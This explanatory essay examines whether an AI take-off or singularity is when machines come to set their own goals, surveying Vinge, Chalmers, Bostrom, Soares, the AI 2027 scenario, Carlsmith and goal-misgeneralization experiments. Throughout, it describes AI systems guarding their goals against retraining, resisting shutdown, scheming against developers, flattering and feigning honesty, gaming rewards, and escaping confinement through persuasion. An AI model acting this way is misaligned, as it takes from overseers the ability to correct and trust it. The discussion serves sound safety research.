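# The singularity as a premise in arguments about when machines will set their own goals

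## What "singularity" and "setting its own goals" mean in this argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, outruns human prediction and control. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use it to date other events, and one of these is the moment when machines stop pursuing only what people told them to pursue and start setting goals of their own. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

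1. AI will reach a point at which it improves itself, each system building a more capable successor.
2. Past that point, humans no longer direct it.
3. So that is when AI will set its own goals.

The premises are close to what a student would find in a handbook. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) describes systems that reach the human level and build better systems in turn, leading to a change after which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict". Müller reports this idea without defending it, and adds that its assumptions still lack detailed investigation. The conclusion, that machines will set their own goals, appears in Wheeler's chapter *Autonomy*, which says that unease about self-governing machines takes its most vivid form in the vision of a superintelligence with "self-generated goals and interests" far from our own.

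Nearly every term in the argument is ambiguous. "Singularity" has at least three meanings and "set its own goals" at least four. Even "direct" can mean either running the research or specifying what each new machine is for, and a laboratory might hand the first over to machines while still doing the second itself. Someone can easily accept the premises on one reading and draw the conclusion on another.

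### Where the word comes from

The usual starting point is Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by a fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about accelerating technology, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary of the conversation, although Transpolitica's book chapter *What is the Singularity?* prints it as von Neumann's own words. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the word its present use in a 1983 magazine article and spread it with an essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). There he remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

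### Three meanings of "singularity"

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the *accelerating change* school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The school's strong claim adds that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

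Vinge's *event horizon* school is about a limit to prediction. Until now, human brains have produced all social and technological progress. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future differs in kind from everything before it. In the strong version, that future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a smarter mind would do requires being as smart as it is. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict where it would move could play at its level.

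The *intelligence explosion* school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop in which smarter designers design still smarter ones. In the strong version of the claim, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement led to only 0.9 others, a single one would set off a series that died out after about ten improvements in all. At 1.1, the series would never die out, and the fiftieth round alone would produce about 117 improvements.

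Yudkowsky's main point is that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, that such a period can't be predicted, and the strong explosion claim, that progress would by then be far faster than the old curve. Extending the curve only up to smarter-than-human AI contradicts neither claim.

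The argument about goals can draw on all three schools at once. Premise 1 describes an intelligence explosion, premise 2 gets much of its appeal from the event horizon, and anyone who wants to put a year on the conclusion will be tempted to read it off an accelerating curve. The schools' core claims allow that combination. The strong event horizon claim is hard to reconcile with the conclusion, because if nobody can predict anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can predict that machines will set their own goals in it. Transpolitica answers this sort of worry with an example. If a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on random radioactive decay, we cannot say when it will explode, but we can say that the result will be devastating. The example shows how we could predict the size of the change, but it helps less with predicting what the machines will do,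 which is the kind of detail that the event horizon is supposed to hide.

In *The Singularity Controversy*, Amnon Eden (2016) of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, identifies three elements that careful accounts of the singularity share: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. The discontinuity is a break in history, and Eden traces the metaphor to black holes rather than to mathematical singularities. Accounts differ on how long the break lasts, from a few hours to several decades. The physicist Eric Chaisson, a critic whom Eden discusses, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity. He argues that superintelligence would be one more step in a long cosmic series, no more important than earlier ones. The argument about goals depends on the discontinuity, because without a break "past that point" doesn't refer to any particular moment.

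Eden also separates a singularity of artificial superintelligence from one of *posthuman* superintelligence, in which people raise their own intelligence by merging with technology. Vinge had already allowed for both. Two of his four routes to superhuman intelligence rely on machines (individual computers and large networks), and two rely on enhancing people (brain-computer interfaces and biology). If the human routes came first, a singularity in Vinge's sense could happen without any machine setting its own goals. The argument therefore needs the artificial kind, and anyone who cites a predicted date for the singularity should check which kind it refers to.

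### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The singularity is also easy to confuse with the levels of AI ability that come before and after it. Transpolitica first equates it with the creation of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A few lines later, it defines the singularity as a break triggered by AIs "comprehensively more intelligent than humans". These could be separate events that happen in different decades.

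In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that each level will follow soon after the one below it, but by "soon after" he means "within decades", so human-level AI could exist for a generation or more before superintelligence appears.

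The *take-off* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the take-off point is its start. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human work, and the *intelligence explosion* is this process happening at a rising pace. Chalmers uses "singularity" for the explosion itself. Treating the explosion as the proposed cause of the singularity is clearer, because a person may believe that AI will speed up AI research without believing that events will escape human prediction and control.

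He also describes a much stricter sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. It depends on a "speed explosion". Imagine that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the designing. The first doubling takes them two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

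If this continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into four years. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers says, though he thinks the limits are probably far above human capacity. The argument about goals needs only a loop that runs strongly enough and long enough for people to lose control of it, not infinitely many generations.

How much of the loop AI would have to take over depends on the type of explosion. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software explosion, in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating, from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs better chip production as well. New factories take longer to build than new models take to train, so "AI improves itself" may describe a rather fast or a rather slow process.

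### Four senses of setting a goal

For "setting its own goals", the basic distinction is between final goals and subgoals. An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and a *subgoal* as a means to another goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about superintelligence, explains final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does.

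Suppose a laboratory tells an AI system to improve a battery. "The system sets its own goals" could mean any of four things. This four-way division is original to this report, though parts of it have precedents.

1. *Choosing subgoals.* The system plans the steps. It decides to read the literature, then to simulate twenty materials, then to test the best three.
2. *Choosing tasks within a broad mandate.* The laboratory left open which kind of battery to work on, and the system picks the chemistry it will study.
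3. *Acquiring unintended final goals.* During training, the developers rewarded high test scores because they expected high scores to mean good batteries. The system turns out to pursue the scores, and it finds a charging schedule that flatters the test while the battery gets no better.
4. *Revising final goals.* The system really was trying to improve batteries. After learning more about the world it decides that batteries do not matter, and turns to something else.

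There is no sharp line between choosing subgoals and choosing tasks. They differ mostly in how much the instruction left open, and neither involves a new final goal. Engineers usually mean roughly this by "autonomy". The Ethics Blog (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes you safely to your destination without your having to steer, accelerate or brake. The blog distinguishes this from a machine's ability to improve itself without guidance, and distinguishes both from the ability to examine and revise one's final goals. Müller calls the engineers' notion relative and gradual, since a system is autonomous with respect to human control only to a certain degree. Because this kind of autonomy comes in degrees, it need not have a starting date, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to give it one.

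"Setting" is arguably the wrong verb for unintended final goals, because they arise from training and neither the developers nor the system chose them. The case belongs on the list because it results in what worries people about machine goals, a machine pursuing something nobody asked for. But the system doesn't have to reflect on its goals, or even have any notion of them, for this to happen.

Revising a final goal does take something like reflection. Of the four, it is the most demanding and the one whose possibility philosophers dispute. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, observes that the technical literature calls a system autonomous if it pursues a fixed goal without guidance, whereas in philosophy the word generally means deciding for oneself what one's goal will be. On the view he finds predominant, an artificial agent cannot rationally choose a new final goal. A system that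 cares only about better batteries can see that fewer good batteries would result if it stopped caring, so given what it cares about, it has every reason to keep the goal. Totschnig thinks this view rests on questionable assumptions about what goals and values are, and that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. If the predominant view is right, no take-off will lead a machine to revise its final goals by rational choice. If Totschnig is right, a machine might revise them as its understanding develops, but he would need a further premise to connect that with a take-off.

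Two theses from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) often come up in this debate. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligent system could therefore have high battery test scores as its only final goal, and its intelligence alone would not correct that goal.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same subgoals, because those subgoals help achieve nearly any goal. A system whose goal is better batteries and one whose goal is high test scores would both be more likely to succeed if they stayed in operation and gained resources.

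Instrumental convergence complicates the list a little. A system may resist being switched off because staying in operation is a subgoal that helps it reach the final goal its developers gave it, which remains unchanged. To an onlooker, it would still seem to have acquired a will of its own.

### Four roles for the take-off

Defining each term doesn't settle the take-off's role in the argument, because the "so" in the third line can stand for at least four different relations.

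The take-off to superintelligence might itself *cause* machines to set their own goals. In the popular version, an AI becomes self-aware, sees everything from a new perspective and disregards its original instructions. Transpolitica describes this version but sets it aside, arguing that the danger comes from greater ability rather than a new perspective. Eden likewise reports that careful accounts reject the idea of human traits "popping into existence" in a machine. A causal account that avoids both objections would have to name an ordinary mechanism. For example, goals might drift a little each time an AI trains its successor, with no human checking any longer.

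A weaker claim is that the take-off is a *necessary condition* for goal-setting, which cannot happen without it but may not follow even then. This claim best fits revising final goals, if one supposes that a machine must understand the world far better than any human before it can judge its own purposes. It fits choosing subgoals very badly, since planning the steps toward a given end doesn't require anything close to superintelligence.

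The take-off can also be treated as a *deadline*. On this reading, machines may acquire their goals at any time, perhaps years earlier and perhaps unnoticed, but people can no longer correct them once the take-off happens. Transpolitica separates how urgently we should act before superintelligence exists from how urgently we will need to react once it does, and says that by then it will probably be too late. Müller adds that the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence depends significantly on the speed of the take-off. We could then learn a good deal from a take-off date about how long people have to find and remove bad goals, but nothing about when the goals first arise.

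Goal-setting can also come first and cause the take-off. Chalmers leaves room for this when he qualifies his argument with "defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as disasters or disinclination. A machine that could design a better machine but had no inclination to do so would not start an explosion, and neither would people who decided against one. The motive might be entirely human, as when a company orders its AI to build the next model. But suppose the battery system concludes that a more capable successor would find a better battery than it could, and starts building one on its own initiative. It would have chosen a subgoal, in the most modest of the four senses, and the take-off would come afterwards.

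## The view that machines will set their own goals once a take-off begins

Vinge and Chalmers both build on an article by Good (1966; Chalmers dates it to 1965), the statistician behind the intelligence explosion school. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Such a machine could design its own improved successors, so the first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Chalmers ends his quotation there, but Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

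With the condition restored, the sentence leaves open what the machine will pursue. Oddly, it also describes people learning how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would have to be cooperative before they knew how to keep it that way.

Vinge did not expect an ultraintelligent machine to be on humanity's side. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence without pursuing its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". The comparison is weak as it stands, because rabbits didn't build humans or have any say in what humans would care about. People will build the first machine of this kind, and presumably they could build it to be helpful.

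Vinge considered two ways of keeping the machine helpful, physical confinement and built-in rules, and rejected both. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Vinge thought that over a few such years the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. Rules strict enough to be safe, he argued, would leave the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and people competing with each other would build the more dangerous model.

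Both arguments are about losing control of machines, which can happen without the machines' goals changing. A prisoner who talks his way out may still want what he wanted on the first day. Vinge also held that people are free to set the singularity's initial conditions. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, but admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### The argument for superintelligence

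Good and Vinge describe the runaway in a few lines. Chalmers turned it into an argument whose steps a reader can accept or reject one at a time. Each step assumes that no defeater, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way:

1. Human-level AI will arrive within centuries.
2. Once it exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So the world will have AI++ within centuries, give or take.

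In 2010, Chalmers wrote that human-level AI would more likely than not arrive before 2100, but that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

He offers two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behavior. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it much faster.

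The second premise depends on people building the first human-level AI with an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible in any obvious way. Making a brain emulation more accurate won't make it smarter. But if a learning algorithm produced the AI, engineers could probably improve the algorithm.

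The third premise introduces the explosion and rests on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, then 49 generations are enough, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines never get more than about 21% beyond where they started. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. He still finds proportionality plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to have large results. He suggests, for example, that the difference between Alan Turing and an average human led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance.

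Readers who doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing can replace it with any ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming. Abilities that correlate with programming would then grow with it, while others might lag. Chalmers suggests that wisdom may correlate less well with intelligence, depending on how intelligence is measured. So an explosion could produce machines that write software far better than any human but are not much better at judging what is worth pursuing. Anyone who expects machines to revise their final goals after a take-off, because they will understand the world so much better, must also assume that this judgment will improve along with their programming.

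Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters of a singularity are motivational. An AI+ might not build a successor because its designers made it reluctant to, or because it sees that a successor isn't in its interest. A defender of the singularity can reply that a single AI+ that greatly values creating its successors would be enough. Chalmers accepts this if that system comes first, but thinks other AI+ systems may be able to restrain it if it comes later.

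None of the premises is about what an AI++ would want. Chalmers discusses values separately, on the working assumption that these systems will have goals, desires and preferences, which he concedes may be anthropomorphism. He also considers AI that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but "lacks goals of its own". He expects that building only this kind of AI would be unstable in the long run, because somebody will eventually create systems with abilities like ours, if only by emulating brains.

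Superintelligence does not by itself imply, then, that machines will set their own goals. Defenders of the view have to add a mechanism that links the two, and they have three to choose from.

### When the designer is a machine

The most direct mechanism depends on the large say that designers have in a system's goals. A programmer who writes an AI by hand can specify its goals. A developer who trains one has less control, as Chalmers points out, and can influence the result only through the starting state, the learning algorithm and the training process. After the take-off, the designer is a machine, so the machine has whatever say a human designer had before.

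Machines' goals could stay the same through a take-off. Chalmers expects each system to pass its values on to its successors by default. For example, he expects people who value scientific progress to create AI systems that value it, and those systems to create successors that value it too. But he sees two ways this could fail. A system might put another goal ahead of passing on its values, for example if saving the world required a powerful successor immediately and left no time to get its values right. Creating or enhancing a mind may also always have unforeseen consequences.

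A small failure rate adds up over a long chain. If each machine in the 49-generation example above has a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, the chance that they survive all 49 handovers is only about 61%. The 99% is made up, and a machine that noticed a fault might repair it, but people at the start of the chain would have to trust every later machine. A faulty goal can be dangerous without being malicious. Chalmers gives the example of a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and he says we cannot expect humans to survive in its world in the long run.

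Strictly speaking, a machine that chooses its successor's goals has not set its own. It may be pursuing the same goal as always, and choosing its successor's goals may be a means to that end. The result is a series of machines in which earlier machines set the goals of later ones, though perhaps none ever changes its own. I suspect many people picture this when they say that AI will set its own goals after the singularity.

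By the standard we apply to people, a machine could start with installed values and become independent later. Humans don't choose their first values, which come from evolution and upbringing, but we still call some adults independent because they can examine those values and reject some of them. A philosopher might object that installing values in an independent mind is incoherent, because being given goals, even good ones, makes a mind dependent, but by that reasoning no human would be independent either.

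One can also object on moral grounds that it is wrong to make a mind want to serve. Vinge's picture of safe superintelligence, "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, makes the worry easy to understand. If machines can have interests, I don't think that worry goes away. But a developer can't leave the values out, since any training process will dispose a system to pursue some things over others, and refusing to choose them only leaves them to accident.

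Chalmers contrasts Hume, who thought a fully rational being could have any values at all, with Kant, who thought some values more rational than others. If Kant is right and more intelligent machines are also more rational, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reject its predecessors' values as irrational. The growth of intelligence would then itself change the machine's goals, which the orthogonality thesis rules out. If rationality also brings morality, as Kant held, we could expect a "morality explosion" and superintelligences that mean well. Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. If Hume is right, a take-off changes goals only through some further process, such as faulty inheritance.

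### Why a self-improving system would guard its goals

The second mechanism combines Bostrom's two theses. Intelligence alone won't correct a bad final goal, and keeping its final goal helps almost any system achieve that goal, as does staying in operation. In a take-off, a system that can rewrite itself can also stop its developers or its own later versions from changing its goals.

If self-improvement preserves the goals a machine was given, the machine never sets its own, which seems to count against the view that a take-off leads machines to do so. Defenders of that view can answer that the system preserves whatever goals it has, which may differ from those its developers tried to give it. If training left the battery system pursuing high test scores, an engineer could notice and retrain it before the take-off. Afterwards, the system would have both a reason to prevent retraining and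 the ability to do so. On this account, the system acquires the accidental goal before the take-off, and the take-off makes that goal permanent.

Self-improvement might also produce a new goal by combining existing ones. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about superhuman AI, notes that an agent can pursue different goals in different circumstances. A company might maximize profit until a disaster strikes nearby, then turn to relief work. A company with a fixed weighting of the two goals might instead donate to relief all year round. Kokotajlo adds that an agent with such divided goals can often gain by modifying itself to pursue a weighted combination.

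If the battery system considers only cost when it designs car batteries and only safety when it designs phone batteries, it passes up safety improvements in cars that would cost almost nothing and savings in phones that would hardly affect safety. With one consistent weighting, it could do better on both cost and safety overall. Once it can edit itself, it has some reason to adopt such a weighting, and it then has a final goal that no human wrote down. The revision is modest, since the system already aimed at both cost and safety, but it is the clearest case I can construct of a machine setting a goal only once it can improve itself.

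The AI researcher Ben Goertzel disputes the view of minds that these arguments rely on. In *Superintelligence* (2015), he accuses Bostrom and Yudkowsky of viewing intelligent systems as "reward-maximizers" and then treating the dangers of reward maximization as dangers of AI in general. He prefers David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence as open-ended development, in which a system reorganizes and outgrows itself together with a changing environment. He also thinks that formal arguments that disaster is possible often turn, in informal discussion, into claims that it is likely.

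Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and Goertzel expects the gap to be significantly shorter than those 16 years. He therefore believes the take-off will be quick, but he doesn't share the belief that usually accompanies this one, that the resulting machine will cling to a fixed goal. If minds routinely outgrow their goals, machines may well set new ones, perhaps more freely than Bostrom's theory allows. In that case, we couldn't confidently predict that a machine would defend one foolish goal forever.

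His charge about exaggeration seems fair to me. The charge about reward maximization is weaker, because the guarding argument doesn't depend on reward. Any system that compares outcomes and plans ahead has some reason to protect whatever it uses to rank them. Real systems may not do this consistently, and Kokotajlo himself warns that the standard model of a goal-maximizing agent is misleading. He observes that humans apply their principles unpredictably in strange situations and sometimes abandon them, and he thinks some future AI systems may do the same.

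### The sharp left turn

The third mechanism doesn't require the machine to redesign anything. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems begin to work very well in areas far beyond those they trained in, including areas that allow them to reshape the world as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He thinks that a system's *alignment*, its fit with what its developers wanted, will predictably fail to generalize along with its abilities. In a follow-up post, he adds that the turn is likely to break many of the alignment properties a system already has.

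Kokotajlo describes a toy experiment showing that an AI can be capable without pursuing the goal its trainers intended. Researchers trained a tiny neural network to find cheese in virtual mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in the top right area. When they moved the cheese, the network still found its way through the maze, but it went straight past the cheese to the top right corner. During training, "get the cheese" and "go to the top right corner, then get the cheese" had produced equally good behavior, so the scores didn't favor the first goal over the second.

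Soares's prediction requires much more than this. Abilities would have to generalize far and fast, the restraint learned in training would have to lag behind, and people would have to fail to step in. The maze network didn't become more capable, let alone suddenly, and anyone watching could see the mistake and retrain it. Soares says in the post that he is summarizing his view instead of arguing for it.

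The opposite view is that alignment generalizes *farther* than capabilities. One reason to take it seriously is that AI systems already grasp human concepts, including what their developers intended, so they wouldn't have to work out what people want afresh in each new area. The usual reply, which Kokotajlo also gives, is that a system may understand an intention without adopting it as a goal. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much an AI works on its own and how much people supervise it. Its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

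That diagnosis helps explain why a take-off might matter. Supervisors who see an AI go wrong in a new area can correct it there, so its restraint may catch up with its ability. During a take-off, the AI would enter new areas faster than people could check its work in the old ones. The left turn would then be worst when research moved fastest, although the gap between skill and intended goal can open up without a take-off, as in the maze.

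### The calendar in AI 2027

The best-known attempt to put dates on these steps is the scenario AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI system to help build the next. OpenBrain writes a "Spec", a document listing the goals and rules its systems should follow, and tries to train each system to internalize it.

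| Date in the scenario | System | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with humans alone | What the system pursues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 times | The Spec, as far as anyone can tell, though it often flatters researchers |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 times | Mostly what the Spec asks for, with some flattery |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 times, rising to 10 by June | What looks good to OpenBrain, with honesty only where training can check it |
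| September 2027 | Agent-4 | About 50 times | More AI research, knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown |

In AI 2027, Agent-3 is the first system to outdo the best human coders, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the scenario's faster ending. The authors chose 2027 because they considered it the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. They thought the events of that year could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster, and in July 2025 they made their median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

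The story contains traces of all three mechanisms, but none in its pure form. By the time OpenBrain trains Agent-4, machines do most of the work, and the Agent-3 copies do try to align Agent-4 to the Spec. They fail for much the same reasons as the human staff: they can't reliably tell success from failure, and the people in charge won't give up enough performance for safety. Agent-4's new goals therefore come from the training process rather than from a machine designer's choice. Training rewards success at hard tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable claims, rewards apparent honesty as much as real honesty.

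In the supplement, Kokotajlo tells the story of a single system's mind in five steps.

1. Training on text gives the AI the ability to play almost any role.
2. Training to follow instructions fixes one role, roughly the intended one, such as a helpful and honest assistant.
3. Long training on independent tasks distorts that role. The AI comes to read "honest" more loosely, for instance. It also learns to gather information and resources because doing so helps it to be a good assistant. Working out that justification every time costs computing effort, so the justification drops away, and the subgoal becomes a final goal.
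4. The goals change less and less, and the AI learns to behave in whatever way training rewards.
5. Many copies of the AI take over AI research, the intelligence explosion begins, and they plausibly scheme against their makers to get what they actually want.

In this account, new final goals appear at step 3 and the explosion comes at step 5, so the goals form before the take-off and become dangerous during it. The order is slightly less clear in the scenario's timeline, where Agent-4 acquires its goals between March and September 2027, when AI is already making research several times faster. If the take-off starts with the superhuman coder, Agent-4's goals form during it. Either way, they form through ordinary training and before superintelligence.

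Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, also estimated which goals a system at the level of Agent-3 would pursue. For each kind of goal, each of them gave a probability that it would feature prominently in a true account of the system's behavior. A system can have several kinds of goals at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
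|---|---|---|---|
| The goals in the written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward, or high scores on the training metric | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Stand-ins for reward, including subgoals that have become final goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Three people who wrote the same story gave estimates that differ by a factor of ten for whether the machine would pursue reward, and by a factor of eight for whether it would pursue the written specification. The "something else" row ranges from science-fiction habits absorbed from training text to an objective morality that any sufficiently smart mind would discover. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving the story's outcome "maybe 10% or 20%", and said an AI's exact goal is so hard to predict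 that any specific guess will probably be wrong.

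## The view that goals depend on training and design, not on a take-off

If Kokotajlo is right that an AI's unintended goals form in training, before the intelligence explosion, then the explosion does little to explain them. Without the last of his five steps, the AI would still have the goals it had at the fourth.

A number of writers accept, at least in outline, that a machine's goals depend on its training and design, not on a take-off. Some also hold the converse, that AI could quickly surpass human ability without any machine having final goals of its own. These claims need separate defenses, because someone might think that a careless training run could produce a bad goal tomorrow and also that nothing without goals will ever reach superintelligence.

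### Power-seeking without a singularity

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review two arguments for thinking that AI could cause a catastrophe. One is about machines that seek power, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Some advanced AI systems will have goals. Power helps with nearly any goal, so some of these systems will seek it.
2. Some of those that seek power will get it.
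3. They will then come into conflict with people, who need the same resources and might interfere with the machines' plans.
4. People will build and release such systems anyway, because they doubt the danger, fear their competitors, or see a system behave well right up to its release.

The other argument is for the singularity. Bales and colleagues use Chalmers's version, described in the previous section, and one from Bostrom. Neither has a premise about the systems' goals. In Bostrom's version, the speed of progress depends on how much skilled effort goes into improving AI and on how hard AI is to improve. Once AI systems supply most of that effort, each gain in their ability increases the effort that goes into the next gain.

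An intelligence explosion would support step 2 of the power-seeking argument because it is one way to end up with a superintelligence, which would presumably be good at getting power. Bales and colleagues list two other ways for machines to gain power, neither of which requires a machine that has improved itself. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become so numerous that they would hold a great deal of power if they cooperated. People might also hand power to the systems because they are useful, as a military might do with its drones. Someone who thinks the singularity is nonsense therefore has one less reason to believe step 2, but still has to deal with the rest of the argument.

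The singularity argument also does not require power-seeking, since a company can order its machines to do AI research. But the two arguments overlap in some cases. A machine might start improving itself because this would help it achieve a goal it already has, or people might start the process and end up with a superintelligence whose goals they never intended.

An AI's goals might even prevent an intelligence explosion. Chalmers allowed for this when he listed disinclination among his "defeaters", the factors that could stop an explosion from happening. Bales and colleagues cite Salib, who argues that an AI may see self-improvement as a risk to avoid because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successors.

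### Carlsmith's three conditions

All this takes for granted that AI systems will have goals, which Bales and colleagues regard as an open question. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, says more precisely what kind of system would be dangerous. It has three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as science, engineering, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
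- *Agentic planning.* It makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power. It could work out what would happen if people tried to turn it off about as well as a human could.

AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, has the second property but lacks the third. It plans, but its model covers only the board, so it can't plan against someone shutting it down. A language model counts as a planner only if it chooses its words to bring about some objective, so writing an excellent business plan on request isn't enough.

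Carlsmith's list does not include self-improvement, and he says explicitly that he isn't assuming a planner can modify itself or keep learning after training. His capability threshold is also well below superintelligence, since a system could meet it by being excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else.

Carlsmith also separates five ideas about take-offs that people often blur together. AI progress might be fast. It might be *discontinuous*, meaning much faster than past trends would have suggested. It might leave one group far ahead of everyone else. It might come from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research or, more narrowly, from a single system that keeps improving itself. Progress could be fast without any of the other four being true. Carlsmith thinks each can make an important difference but that serious risks can arise without them, and his argument assumes none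 of them.

A fast take-off matters in his account mainly because it leaves less time to correct mistakes. Weak systems that lie or grab resources give people a warning, and a rapid rise in ability shortens the time between the first such warning and the arrival of systems that nobody can stop.

Without assuming a take-off, he still estimated a probability of about 5% that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised the estimate to more than 10%. He calls it highly unstable, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

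### How training produces a goal nobody chose

The simplest way to get an unintended goal is to reward the wrong thing. Bales and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the developers rewarded points, presumably expecting points to go with winning. The system learned to steer in circles and collect points indefinitely. A stranger problem is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the developers reward exactly the right thing and the system still learns to pursue something else.

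Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this failure on purpose in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their main example, CoinRun, a video game character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts by trial and error and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, so the reward itself was correct. But in every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

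The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. As with the cheese in Kokotajlo's maze example, training had rewarded getting the coin and going right equally, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Further experiments suggested that the agent's goal was to go right rather than to reach the wall.

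To call this a wrong goal, the researchers had to distinguish it from a plain breakdown. Their definition compares two explanations of the path τ that a system takes through a new level. The first supposes that the system is pursuing some goal R, and averages over all the goals it might have:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over every goal R

Here p(τ | R) is the chance that an agent with goal R would take this path, and η(R) is how plausible that goal was to begin with. The second explanation, p_device(τ), averages in the same way over mechanisms that aren't optimizing for anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward in the new levels and p_agent(τ) is, on average, greater than p_device(τ). The system does badly, but its behavior makes more sense if it is pursuing a goal. For example, a character that runs neatly past the coin to the end of the level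 seems to be pursuing a goal, unlike one that gets stuck in a corner.

This definition describes how a system behaves and doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a final goal. The researchers found that one part of the network chose the moves and another estimated how much reward to expect. The two parts had learned different stand-ins for the coin, so the system may not have had a single goal.

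A further experiment is closer to what Kokotajlo fears, a subgoal becoming a final goal. The agent moved through a maze, collecting keys to open chests, and earned reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key. The researchers then reversed the ratio. The agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

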